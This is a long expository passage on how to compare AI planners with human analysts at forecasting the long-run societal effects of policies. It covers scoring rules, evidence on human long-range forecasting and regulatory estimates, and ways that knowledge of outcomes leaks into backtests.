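# Testing whether AI planners foresee long-run societal effects better than human analysts

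## What a fair comparison of foresight has to measure

Before a government adopts a policy, someone usually has to estimate its effects. Human analysts (subject experts, officials or skilled generalist forecasters) have traditionally done this work. AI planners, which are AI systems that propose courses of action and predict their effects, can now do some of it too. Researchers have begun to compare the two, mostly on questions whose answers are known within months. But many important decisions depend on long-run societal effects, which are changes in society that a policy causes and that appear only after years, often outside the policy's stated aim.

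The US opioid crisis illustrates why such effects are hard to use in a test. A forecaster may never think of the effect, and an examiner may be unable to say, years later, how much of it the policy caused. In August 2010, a new version of the painkiller OxyContin, meant to be harder to inject or snort, came onto the market. According to *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, a study of overdose deaths in West Virginia, this and other measures largely succeeded in reducing overdoses from prescription opioids. They may also have pushed people with untreated addiction towards heroin and fentanyl, which were cheaper and easier to get. An analyst who forecast only prescription overdoses could have scored well and missed this switch. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* describes the research on cause and effect as limited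 and mixed, with some studies dating the move to heroin to before 2010, when most of the policy changes had yet to happen.

### Events, effects and surprises

The word "foresight" is used for three different tasks. Event forecasting means estimating the probability that an event, such as a parliament passing a law, will happen by a given date. Effect forecasting means estimating how much a policy will change an outcome compared with what would have happened without it, a difference economists call the treatment effect. The third task is identifying effects that nobody asked about.

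A driving ban in Mexico City shows how much these can differ. Since 1989 the city has barred most drivers from using their cars on one weekday a week, depending on the last digit of the license plate, and in July 2008 it extended the ban to Saturdays. A forecaster who predicted that the city would extend the ban and that drivers would obey it would have been right about both. *Saturday Driving Restrictions Fail to Improve Air Quality in Mexico City* (Davis, 2017) describes compliance with the program as near universal, because the police impound offenders' cars for 48 hours.

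The same forecaster could still have been badly wrong about air quality. An analysis before the extension predicted that Saturday vehicle emissions would fall by 17 per cent for carbon monoxide and 16 per cent for nitrogen oxides and large particulates. Davis compared hourly readings from the city's monitoring stations before and after the change, allowing for season, weather and the underlying trend. The average effect across eight pollutants was close to zero. The clearest fall was in carbon monoxide, at 2.8 per cent. Vehicles emit 99 per cent of the city's carbon monoxide, so the prediction had implied a fall of nearly 17 per cent.

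Drivers had found ways round the ban. Public transport ridership did not rise, and the evidence suggests that people got lifts from relatives, friends and neighbors instead. *The Effect of Driving Restrictions on Air Quality in Mexico City* (Davis, 2008) found that the weekday ban had increased the number of vehicles in circulation, and other research suggests that pollution may have risen 12 to 24 months after that ban began. A question about compliance would not prompt anyone to consider that drivers might buy second cars.

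*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested language models on published findings from economics and social science, and found that they failed systematically where a policy's measured effect was counterintuitive. A set of questions drawn mainly from policies that worked as intended would hide that weakness.

The wording of a question can also confuse what happens after a policy with what the policy causes. Someone may rightly expect higher unemployment if a government passes a stimulus package, because governments pass such packages in recessions. This is a conditional forecast (a forecast of what will happen if a stated event occurs), not an estimate of the stimulus's effect. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes a way to separate the two. Forecasters predict the outcome assuming that the government adopts the policy immediately, predict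 it again without the policy, and report the difference. One of the two forecasts is always hard to score because its condition is never met.

Experiments come closer to a usable answer because a control group shows roughly what would have happened without the policy. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had language models read the research plans of recent studies, most of them randomized trials, and forecast the size of the effects. Vivalt measures each error in standard deviations of the outcome, which puts wages and test scores on the same scale, and then squares it. Because measured effects contain sampling error, Vivalt also subtracts the square of the study's standard error where possible. If a model forecasts 0.10 and the study reports 0.25 with a standard error of 0.10, the squared error is 0.0225 and the adjusted figure is 0.0125.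 One benchmark is a forecast of zero for every effect, which in Mexico City would have been more accurate than the analysis made before the extension.

Scoring the discovery of side effects is much less settled. *Second-Order Policy Effects as State Transitions* (Shu, 2026) offers one approach, using 96 named policies and seven categories of harmful side effect, including gaming of the rules and shifting burdens onto others. Recall is the share of the relevant categories that a method names, and precision is the share of its named categories that are relevant. Both are necessary because a method can get perfect recall by naming every category. Shu's own simulator flagged all seven and reached a recall of 1.00 with a precision of 0.42. When Shu limited it to two categories per policy, recall fell to 0.74 and precision rose to 0.79. These results so far provide little evidence about real foresight,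 because the answer key is Shu's own coding of each policy's risks rather than a record of what followed, and no human analysts took part.

Most forecasting tests don't measure how well forecasters generate questions, because the organizers write the questions themselves. Yet this may be the hardest part of the work. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call generating good questions the most cognitively demanding job they would give their forecasters.

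### Scoring a probability

Event forecasts are much easier to score, which is probably one reason so much of the evidence concerns them. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. Suppose an AI planner gives a law a 0.7 chance of passing, an analyst gives it 0.4, and the law passes. The planner scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and the analyst scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. If the law had failed, the analyst would have done better, scoring 0.16 to the planner's 0.49. One question is therefore almost no evidence of skill, so comparisons use average scores over many questions.

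The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters minimize their expected score, where lower is better, only by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q. A forecaster who believes 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21 when stating 0.7, 0.25 when stating 0.9, and 0.30 when stating 1.

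Plain accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster leaned the right way, lacks this property. It gives a forecast of 0.51 the same credit as one of 0.99, and Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, advise against ever using it as the primary measure. They are also wary of calibration, which checks whether events given a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time. A forecaster who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1 per cent chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about which of them is more likely to be chosen.

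The Brier score can undervalue foresight about rare events, which matters for policy. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 even-odds questions and 50 questions about events with a 5 per cent chance. A forecaster who foresees every rare event perfectly, but adds nothing on the even-odds questions, averages about 0.125. Another who has no insight into the rare events, but cuts the average on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15, averages about 0.10 overall and ranks higher. For long-run effects that ranking may well be backwards, since one rare and severe side effect can matter more than many even-odds events. Reporting the rare events separately would at least show the difference.

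A proper scoring rule also no longer encourages honest forecasts when only first place counts. In September 2024, the answers to many questions about US policy in 2025 depended on the coming presidential election. A forecaster who treated one result as certain had a much better chance of finishing first than one who honestly averaged over both. Long-run policy questions also share hidden causes, such as a recession or a war, so a hundred questions may provide far fewer than a hundred independent tests.

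### Horizons and cutoffs

The horizon of a forecast is the time between making it and learning the outcome. With a ten-year horizon, a test begun today would not produce results until 2036. A backtest avoids this wait by replaying a past situation and scoring what a forecaster would have said before the outcome. Its main danger is contamination, meaning that knowledge of the outcome reaches the forecaster through training data, search results or the wording of the question.

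Developers publish a knowledge cutoff for most models, the date after which they say the training data contains nothing. These dates are approximate, and a test can depend heavily on which one the researcher picks. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026), a test on registered clinical trials, lists two dates for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5: March 2025 for reliable knowledge and August 2025 for the end of training. The number of comparisons that count as uncontaminated falls from 52 with the earlier date to five with the later one.

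Hindsight is an even worse problem for human analysts than for AI planners, because an analyst who knows how a famous policy turned out cannot forget it for an experiment. A backtest therefore has to use human forecasts that were written down at the time.

### What the two sides must share

AI planners and human analysts can end up taking different tests even when nobody knows the answers yet. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that uses only questions about the future. The models in its first round in 2024 are long out of date, but the design shows how much a single score can leave out.

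A fair comparison has to account for whether the model has seen human forecasts. The best model in that round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, improved its Brier score from 0.136 to 0.122 when the researchers gave it the human crowd's current forecasts from prediction markets and similar sites. A model that sees the crowd's forecast can match human performance by repeating it, without any foresight. Paleka and colleagues suggest showing the crowd's forecast to the model openly and measuring how much the model improves on it.

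The groups also had different amounts of time. Members of the public had an hour for 20 questions, while superforecasters, generalists selected for high accuracy in past tournaments, had nine days for the same number. About halfway through, the superforecasters also began to read and discuss one another's reasoning. They scored 0.096 and the public scored 0.121. Much of that gap is presumably due to skill, but this design gives no way to separate the effect of skill from that of the extra time and discussion.

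Which side does better can depend on how much time they have. In *PaperBench* (2025), a test of replicating AI research papers, OpenAI's o1 model made most of its progress in the first hour. It led the human participants early but fell behind them after 24 hours. Newer models have surely changed when humans pull ahead. But a policy assessment can take months, and a comparison that lasts an afternoon may favor whichever side starts faster.

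A fair comparison also has to account for the number of forecasters behind each score. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a mean forecast never scores worse than the average of the individual scores. For example, if two people give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to an event that happens, their scores are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13, while their mean forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09. In ForecastBench, the superforecasters' result came from the median of about eight people's forecasts per question, and the public's from the median of about 49, whereas each leading model entry was a single forecast. Karger and colleagues also entered combinations of nine model forecasts, but none made the top ten.

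Combining models' forecasts can also make them more accurate. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which the median forecast of twelve models was about as accurate as a human crowd. The gain depends on the models making different mistakes. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, adding a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can help more than adding a stronger one that duplicates the rest. Comparing twelve copies of one model with twelve people would therefore be unfair, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes.

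A fair comparison need not give both sides the same tools. Vivalt's models worked without web search or code, which is a sensible way to keep them from seeing the results. But they would be at a disadvantage against an analyst with a library and a statistics package. If the aim is to compare judgment, both sides should work from the same file under the same limits. A ministry deciding whom to rely on would do better to let each side work as it normally does and record what that costs.

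Whichever design researchers choose, readers need to know the test conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, covers details that also apply to tests of foresight: the number of human participants, their qualifications and recruitment, the time and tools they had, and any important difference between their test and the model's.

### Which humans

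The qualifications matter because "human analyst" can mean quite different people. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists and superforecasters about threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about long-run threats from AI. After four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither group had materially changed the other's views. An AI planner that agreed with one group would have disagreed with the other, and nobody can say which group forecast better until the outcomes are known.

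If a planner beats an official assessment, that supports only the claim that it improves on what the government uses now. This may be the most useful result for the government concerned, but it does not establish that the planner is better than good human analysts, since the assessment may have been poor.

The human in the comparison may also be using AI. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of building AI agents, two people attempted each task as a human baseline, and the rules let them use Anthropic's Claude Code assistant. The AI agent did worse than the better of the two on most tasks, but it was being compared with a person who could use AI. In forecasting, the survey cites a preregistered study in which AI assistance improved people's accuracy even when the researchers had prompted the assistant to be overconfident. If a planner working alone beats analysts who have such help, there is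 a good case that the analysts add nothing to the forecast. Beating unaided analysts is weaker evidence, because a government that can afford the planner can also give it to its analysts.

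## How well human analysts have foreseen changes over five to twenty-five years

Beating human analysts at long-run forecasting means little if the analysts do no better than chance. There is little evidence on whether they do better, partly because 25-year forecasts take 25 years to score. In his Expert Political Judgment project, which began in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock mostly asked specialists about political and economic events one to five years away. They struggled to do better than well-educated people from other fields, and had trouble beating forecasts that simply extended past frequencies. In a small side exercise, he also asked for forecasts 10 and 25 years ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored those answers after the 25-year questions came due in 2022.

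### Nuclear weapons and borders

Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates for nuclear status, including Pakistan, Iran and Sweden, would declare itself a nuclear power, backed by at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes through secession, war or negotiation. Forecasters counted as experts on nuclear proliferation in 1988 if they had spent a good part of their career on it, while in 1997 experts on either topic had to have written about it. Four forecasters in 1988 and eleven in 1997 qualified as experts on proliferation, and nine in 1997 qualified as experts on borders.

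The working conditions were poor. Most forecasters finished the nuclear questions in about an hour, or about one minute for each of the 63 probabilities. They could answer only in multiples of 0.1 from 0 to 1, and were told to enter zero if the probability seemed closer to zero than to 0.1. As a result, 65 per cent of the answers were zero. This rounding has little effect on Brier scores, but it hides the difference between a forecaster who saw a 4 per cent chance and one who saw none. That difference could determine whether anyone prepares for a rare and severe side effect of a policy.

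Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters with two mechanical rules. One always predicts no change. The other gives every question the frequency with which change really occurred over the period, such as 12 per cent for nuclear status over 25 years. Nobody could have known those frequencies in advance, so a forecaster who beats the second rule must have some ability to tell the likely cases from the unlikely ones. These are the average Brier scores, where lower is better:

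| Topic and horizon | Always "no change" | True frequency | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

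The proliferation experts averaged 0.034 across all horizons, and the non-experts averaged 0.057. On borders, the experts averaged 0.097 and the non-experts 0.092, a difference small enough to be chance. Both groups still beat the mechanical rules on borders, so border changes could be forecast to some degree, but expertise didn't help.

The proliferation experts were better than non-experts at predicting which countries would go nuclear. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 0.72 to the changes that happened and 0.09 to those that did not, while non-experts gave 0.52 and 0.13. When experts put the probability of a country going nuclear above 0.5, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for non-experts.

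Accuracy also fell faster over time on borders than on proliferation. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that each extra year of horizon raised the Brier score by 0.005 on borders and 0.002 on proliferation, so error grew about 2.5 times as fast on borders. That ratio is rough because the slopes are heavily rounded, but the table shows the same pattern. One explanation they consider is that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while the causes of secession and border wars are much less settled.

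They also suspect that the experts' method was fairly simple and that four questions might reproduce most of it: whether a country has an active weapons program, whether it sees a threat to its existence, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether sanctions, military strikes or aid could make it stop. If that is right, a test of an AI planner on such topics should include this checklist as a baseline, because a planner could match the experts by applying it without having any insight of its own.

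The finding about proliferation rests on few events. The main significance test counts 126 combinations of country, year and horizon, but only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and Pakistan and North Korea appear in both rounds. The experts' advantage did survive some rescoring, and it grew slightly when the researchers treated Iran as having acquired the bomb. But a nuclear war would have reversed the ranking on a separate set of questions. In 1997 the experts put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5 per cent on average, and the non-experts at 13 per cent. Had such a war broken out by 2007, the experts would have scored 0.85 on the war questions, worse than the non-experts' 0.73. With only one outcome to go on, nobody can say whether the experts judged that risk well or were lucky.

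People also tend to miscalculate how probabilities accumulate over long horizons. If an event has the same probability f in each period, and the periods are independent, the probability that it happens at least once in T periods is 1 − (1 − f)^T. A 0.2 chance over five years therefore becomes 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67, over 25 years. Most forecasters who started at 0.1 or higher raised their later estimates by less than the formula implies. They may have had reasons, since real risks can fall over time, but Tetlock and colleagues think it more likely that people stayed too close to their first number. An AI planner can do this calculation instantly and might beat people at 25 years for that reason alone, so a test of judgment should give both sides the formula.

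Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy most at the 25-year horizon, so the number of people whose forecasts are averaged into a human score matters more at that horizon than at shorter ones.

### What slow-moving questions leave out

The researchers deliberately chose slow-moving subjects. Some scholars hold that forecasting world politics decades ahead is impossible, and the researchers wanted to find any topic on which those scholars might be wrong. They used subjects on which between 5 and 25 per cent of cases changed over 25 years, and countries where an attentive reader of the news could imagine a change. This ruled out questions that forecasters were certain to get wrong, such as asking in 1997 who would be US president in 2022, as well as trivially easy ones, such as whether Iceland would build a nuclear bomb. Tetlock and colleagues concede that these choices favored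 the forecasters, as did a fairly calm period of history.

That choice excludes anything that moves quickly, such as prices or election results. More importantly for policy, none of the questions were about the effects of government action. The questions also covered things whose meaning stayed fairly stable for 25 years, unlike many social outcomes.

The study is good evidence that some experts can foresee some slow changes decades ahead, but weak evidence about whether they can foresee long-run societal effects. Of its two topics, border changes are probably the closer match to those effects, because the effects of most policies depend on how people and institutions respond. Expertise gave no advantage in forecasting border changes.

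Scores on different sets of questions cannot be compared directly. Always predicting no change scores 0.12 on the 25-year nuclear questions and 0.23 on the border questions, only because borders changed more often. If a planner scored 0.10 on some other set of 25-year questions, no one could tell whether it was better or worse than these experts until people had answered the same questions.

### Why most older forecasts cannot fill the gap

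*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), concluded that it was difficult to learn much from past long-range forecasts, although people have published them for decades and they ought to provide a much larger sample. The review concentrated on forecasts of ten years or more.

Many forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters predicted that reliable weather forecasts would arrive between 1972 and 1988, but they didn't specify how reliable. Other forecasts are precise, such as one from 1972 that put the concentration of carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check, because the statistics may be missing. Researchers who tried to check a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have passed a million people by 2000 found figures for other years but not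 for 2000.

The forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so it is hard to tell whether they were overconfident. Getting half of one's predictions right is a good result at 50 per cent confidence but a poor one at 90. Few exercises included a baseline, such as a poll of educated people or an extended trend line, so a high success rate might only mean that the questions were easy.

Forecasters often had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known exercises later checked whether the forecasts were accurate. When one method seemed to beat another, the lack of a randomized design usually made it impossible to say why. It was also unclear how far these findings applied to Open Philanthropy's own decisions. Its staff wrote most of their forecasts quickly while preparing grants, and many were too imprecise to score. Officials preparing a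 policy under a deadline are probably in a similar position.

Open Philanthropy also paid for a new study of old forecasts, but the results were disappointing. The study treated every forecast as a claim about the year something would first happen, which produced some odd judgments. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from it.

In his review, Muehlhauser went back to the published scores and found that experts' accuracy declined less over time than Tetlock had suggested. Tetlock had written that it declined towards chance five years out, and people often repeat this as if experts knew nothing beyond that point. The Good Judgment Project, a later tournament that Tetlock helped run, also provides some evidence, although most of its forecasts looked only one to six months ahead. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were roughly at chance in picking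 the right side, while superforecasters were clearly better than chance and about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Superforecasters' skill may therefore fade slowly, but extending that result from one year to ten is a guess.

### Social scientists against simple models

A missing baseline is the easiest of these gaps to fill, because a computer can produce one in seconds. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) compared social scientists' forecasts with several baselines. In its first tournament, 86 teams forecast up to 12 monthly measures of American society from May 2020 to April 2021. The measures included life satisfaction, political polarization, support for the two main parties, and racial and gender bias. Every team received the same 39 months of past data. Six months later, 120 teams entered a second tournament,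 with six more months of data.

The simple models were the historical average, a random walk (which starts from the latest value and adds changes like those seen before) and a straight trend line. The scientists did significantly better than all three on only one of the 12 measures in the first tournament and on five in the second. Their errors on political polarization in the second tournament were about twice those of the trend line.

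In the first tournament, the Collaborative gave 802 members of the American public the same data as the scientists and found no significant overall difference in accuracy between the two groups' forecasts. The scientists were more accurate on four measures, including life satisfaction and polarization.

The first forecasts were made in the opening months of the COVID-19 pandemic, which made the task harder for everyone, and no forecast covered more than a year. Knowledge of how societies change might help more over ten years than over one, or errors might accumulate, and we can't tell from these tournaments which is true. Scientists with expertise in the particular topic were more accurate, as were those who used simpler models and relied on past data, so there is reason to recruit topic specialists for any comparison with an AI planner. But only one of the top teams from the first tournament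 was among the winners of the second, so it would be risky to pick the best human forecasters from a single round.

The main lesson for testing AI planners is to compare them with trend lines as well as with human experts. A planner could outperform a panel of social scientists on these measures and still predict less accurately than a trend line, in which case a ministry would do better to use the trend line.

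### Official estimates of what a regulation will do

Governments record some forecasts that, unlike those about borders or public attitudes, predict the effects of policies. US agencies estimate the costs and benefits of major regulations before adopting them, and researchers occasionally check years later what happened.

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared agencies' cost estimates with actual costs for 28 rules. Agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated the cost of three. For rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the workplace safety agency OSHA, estimates of the cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, were often accurate. Errors in these estimates went in both directions about equally. Estimates of total cost were too high largely because agencies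 misjudged how much a rule would change, for example how much pollution it would remove. If a rule removed less pollution than expected, its benefits were probably smaller too.

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson used a loose definition of "accurate" in their 1999 working paper. They counted an estimate as accurate if the later figure fell within 25 per cent of it, or within the range the agency gave.

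Many of the errors described in the same paper came from failing to foresee what people would do. Before setting a limit on residues of the chemical hexachlorobenzene, officials expected that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but farmers took steps to reduce the contamination and destroyed three. When analysts first estimated the cost of phasing out ozone-depleting CFCs, nobody had a commercial way to make the substitute that most new American car air conditioners would contain from 1991. Sometimes the change came from a different policy. Analysts of the 1990 limits on sulfur dioxide missed about two million tons of reductions that would have happened anyway, partly because railroad deregulation made cleaner coal cheaper to ship.

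But an official estimate is not always the agency's best guess. Harrington and colleagues note that several environmental laws encourage agencies to estimate the maximum cost. An agency may also want figures that will hold up in court, which favors assuming known technology over inventions that might appear later. An AI planner asked for its best guess could therefore beat the official figures without having better foresight. A test could account for this by adding a baseline that lowers each official cost estimate by the average excess in earlier cases. If a planner beat the official estimates but not this baseline, its advantage would reflect only the agencies' tendency to overestimate costs.

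Later reviews give more mixed results. In *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, Morgenstern (2018) reviewed cost estimates for eight federal rules and found six too high, two too low and none accurate. Of 18 estimates of benefits or effectiveness, ten were too high, six too low and two accurate. Morgenstern describes this as a slight tendency to overestimate both. But five of the six high cost estimates and five of the six low benefit estimates come from a single study of efficiency standards for household appliances. When that study is excluded, agencies overestimated benefits or effectiveness in ten of 13 cases, but costs in only one of three. Most of those 13 cases concern toxic releases from factories, so this pattern may not extend to other policies.

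Two of the cases show how far a policy's effects can differ from the plan. A federal rule required egg farmers to control a type of Salmonella found almost exclusively in eggs. A researcher compared illnesses from that type with illnesses from other types and could not detect any effect of the rule. The second case is a national market in which power plants traded permits to emit sulfur dioxide. Permits moved from plants west of the Mississippi to eastern plants with more people living nearby. In 2002, the one year studied, health damage was several billion dollars higher than it would have been without trading. Even a perfect forecast of total emissions would have missed this increase, because the total was the same with or without trading.

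Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, examined 28 retrospective studies of 13 EPA rules. For nearly 70 per cent of the rules, firms complied in ways that differed substantially from what the agency had expected. Only a few of the studies provided much information about a rule's total cost. Fraas and colleagues consider the older evidence of overestimated costs only suggestive, because the earlier reviews were small, often covered the same rules and sometimes used rough substitutes for the real costs.

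Fraas (2025), in *Administrative Initiatives to Advance Retrospective Analysis*, finds that thorough studies of existing US rules remain rare after 40 years of routine advance estimates. The OECD's *Retrospective evaluation of chemical regulations* attributes the shortage to weak incentives, since neither regulators nor regulated firms have much reason to check a rule's effects once it is in force. It also notes that benefits are often harder to measure than costs. The rules studied are also unrepresentative. Eight of the 25 rules in the 1999 working paper used market incentives such as tradable permits, although such rules were a tiny fraction of all regulation.

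### The human baselines still missing

The human baseline for slow geopolitical change extends to 25 years, though it comes from a few dozen people working in a hurry. Later studies have checked official estimates of the direct costs and results of regulation for a few dozen rules, nearly all American. These studies mostly count how many estimates were too high or too low, so they do not show how quickly accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens. The Forecasting Collaborative provides a baseline for public attitudes and well-being over periods of up to a year. Researchers have also collected people's forecasts of trial results. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about much longer horizons, but many of its questions will not be resolved for decades.

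A test of AI planners most needs a large set of probability forecasts, made by skilled people before a policy began, of how much the policy would change some outcome five or more years later. None of these records contains such a set. The gap is even bigger for side effects. The official analyses that Harrington and colleagues examined generally left out discouraged investment, slower innovation and shifts to other products. If the analysts never wrote down forecasts of these effects, nobody can now compare their foresight with an AI planner's.

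Researchers can still create new baselines if they start before the outcomes are known. Fraas and colleagues recommend that an agency plan the later evaluation when it adopts a rule, choosing the outcomes, data and methods in advance. The agency could record forecasts from its own analysts, outside specialists and an AI planner at the same time. Tetlock and colleagues suggest replacing the 11-point scale with one that allows very small probabilities. They also suggest that researchers who disagree about long-range forecasting take turns choosing questions, so that neither side can fill the test with easy or impossible questions.

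## How knowledge of the outcome spoils tests on past policies

Backtests are appealing because researchers have already measured the effects of many old policies. An examiner could give an AI planner the documents available in 1995, ask what a law passed that year would do by 2005, and check the answer right away. But nearly every current model has also trained on text written after 2005, which may describe what the law did.

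### Why a correct answer proves little

*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) argues that careful scoring cannot separate a model's foresight from its memory of the outcome. The examiner wants to know what a model would have answered if it had been trained the same way but only on text available in 1995, and can observe only the answers of a model trained on later text as well. If that model correctly predicts that a rise in the minimum wage will not reduce employment, it may have reasoned well from the 1995 documents or reproduced the finding of a later journal article. The correct answer is no evidence for one explanation over the other. Economists call what the examiner wants to know non-identified, which means that more data of the same kind, such as a thousand correct answers about old policies, would not reveal it.

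Wrong answers are also hard to interpret. A model told to act as a forecaster in 1995 may do worse because a worse answer fits the role, even though its parameters (the numbers set in training) still encode the outcome. Failure to recall an outcome is weak evidence that the model has not stored it, because a differently worded question might draw it out. Memorization tests can therefore establish only a minimum for how much a model has stored.

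The objection applies only to some uses of a model on old documents. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened next. Copying a company's name from a 2007 report passes this check, but judging whether a 2007 article about housing is optimistic fails it, because knowing about the 2008 crisis changes how the article reads. Listing risks also fails. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Meta's Llama models named COVID-19 among the risks firms faced before the pandemic. An examiner who credited the models with discovering that risk would be rewarding hindsight, and an examiner could make the same mistake with a policy's side effects.

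### How the outcome reaches the model

The most direct way for an AI planner to learn a past policy's outcome is through its training data. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the name of an economic series and a date. For dates before its October 2023 cutoff, the model could give some closing values of the S&P 500 share index exactly, and unemployment rates to a tenth of a percentage point. It recalled share prices better for prominent companies and recent periods. A similar pattern probably affects tests on past policies, because the policies with the best evidence about their effects are also the ones people have written about most.

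A model's stated cutoff gives only rough protection against knowledge of later events. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o, which also had an October 2023 cutoff, for the date in 2023 when President Biden met Xi Jinping. It replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. It may have guessed, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit. A model can also get later facts from the standing instructions that a developer adds to a chatbot. The instructions for one version of Anthropic's Claude, which had a November 2024 cutoff, reportedly mentioned the presidential inauguration of January 2025. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release.

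A model's stated training cutoff can also be too late. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) searched the main training text of OLMo-2, an open model, for passages from US Federal Reserve statements and minutes. The latest document they found was from 2 November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff.

A forecaster with access to a search engine can also find the outcome by looking it up. Researchers usually set a date filter so that the engine returns only older pages. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested such filters on 393 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. They set the filter to the day each question opened and collected about 100 pages per question. With Google, 71 per cent of questions had at least one page that revealed major later information,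 and 41 per cent had at least one that stated the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81 and 55 per cent.

Some pages had changed since publication. A missile-tracking page first published in 2017 included launches up to 2023. Other pages showed newer links beside an old article, such as a 2016 article whose sidebar reported a North Korean missile launch in December 2023. Sometimes the page's own date was wrong. What a page left out could also reveal the answer. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

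These leaks had a large effect on scores. El Lahib and colleagues took 93 questions from 2025 for which Google had returned a page stating the answer, and had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b forecast them. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages, hardly better than the 0.25 for always answering 0.5, and 0.108 with the pages that leaked most. The effect on an ordinary set of questions would be smaller, because these 93 all had a serious leak. The same model also judged which pages leaked, although its judgments agreed closely with those of human annotators. Leaks were more common for older questions, which is the most worrying result for policy backtests. About 46 per cent of Google's pages contained later information when the filter was set to 2021 or 2022, against 27 per cent for 2025, so a filter set to 1995 could well let through even more.

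Even after the leaking pages are removed, search results can still hint at the outcome, because the search engine ranks old pages using later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with a filter that allowed only pages from before 2020, and one of the top results explained the Electoral College. That is an odd match for the date unless the ranking reflects the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute. In a policy backtest, this kind of ranking could put an obscure early warning at the top of the results because it later proved right. An analyst at the time would have had to find it among many warnings that came to nothing.

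A test question can itself reveal information about the outcome. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2025 backtest that asks whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known in 2025 only if it was no. They found that at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10 per cent in another, allowed a similar deduction. The problem is worse when questions are written from later news reports. One such question asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would ask unless it had happened. Policy questions can reveal information less obviously. Anyone asked whether a harder-to-abuse painkiller will increase heroin deaths already knows which side effect to consider.

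### Detecting a remembered outcome

A model that can state an outcome with nothing to reason from must have stored something about that outcome. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) test for this in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. They give Llama-3.3-70B a company's name, its stock ticker and a date, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day. The model can answer "up", "down" or "unknown". The researchers add the probabilities it assigns to "up" and "down" before answering, and call the sum the lookahead propensity. The sum is near 1 when the model is very likely to answer "up" or "down", and near 0 when it is very likely to answer "unknown".

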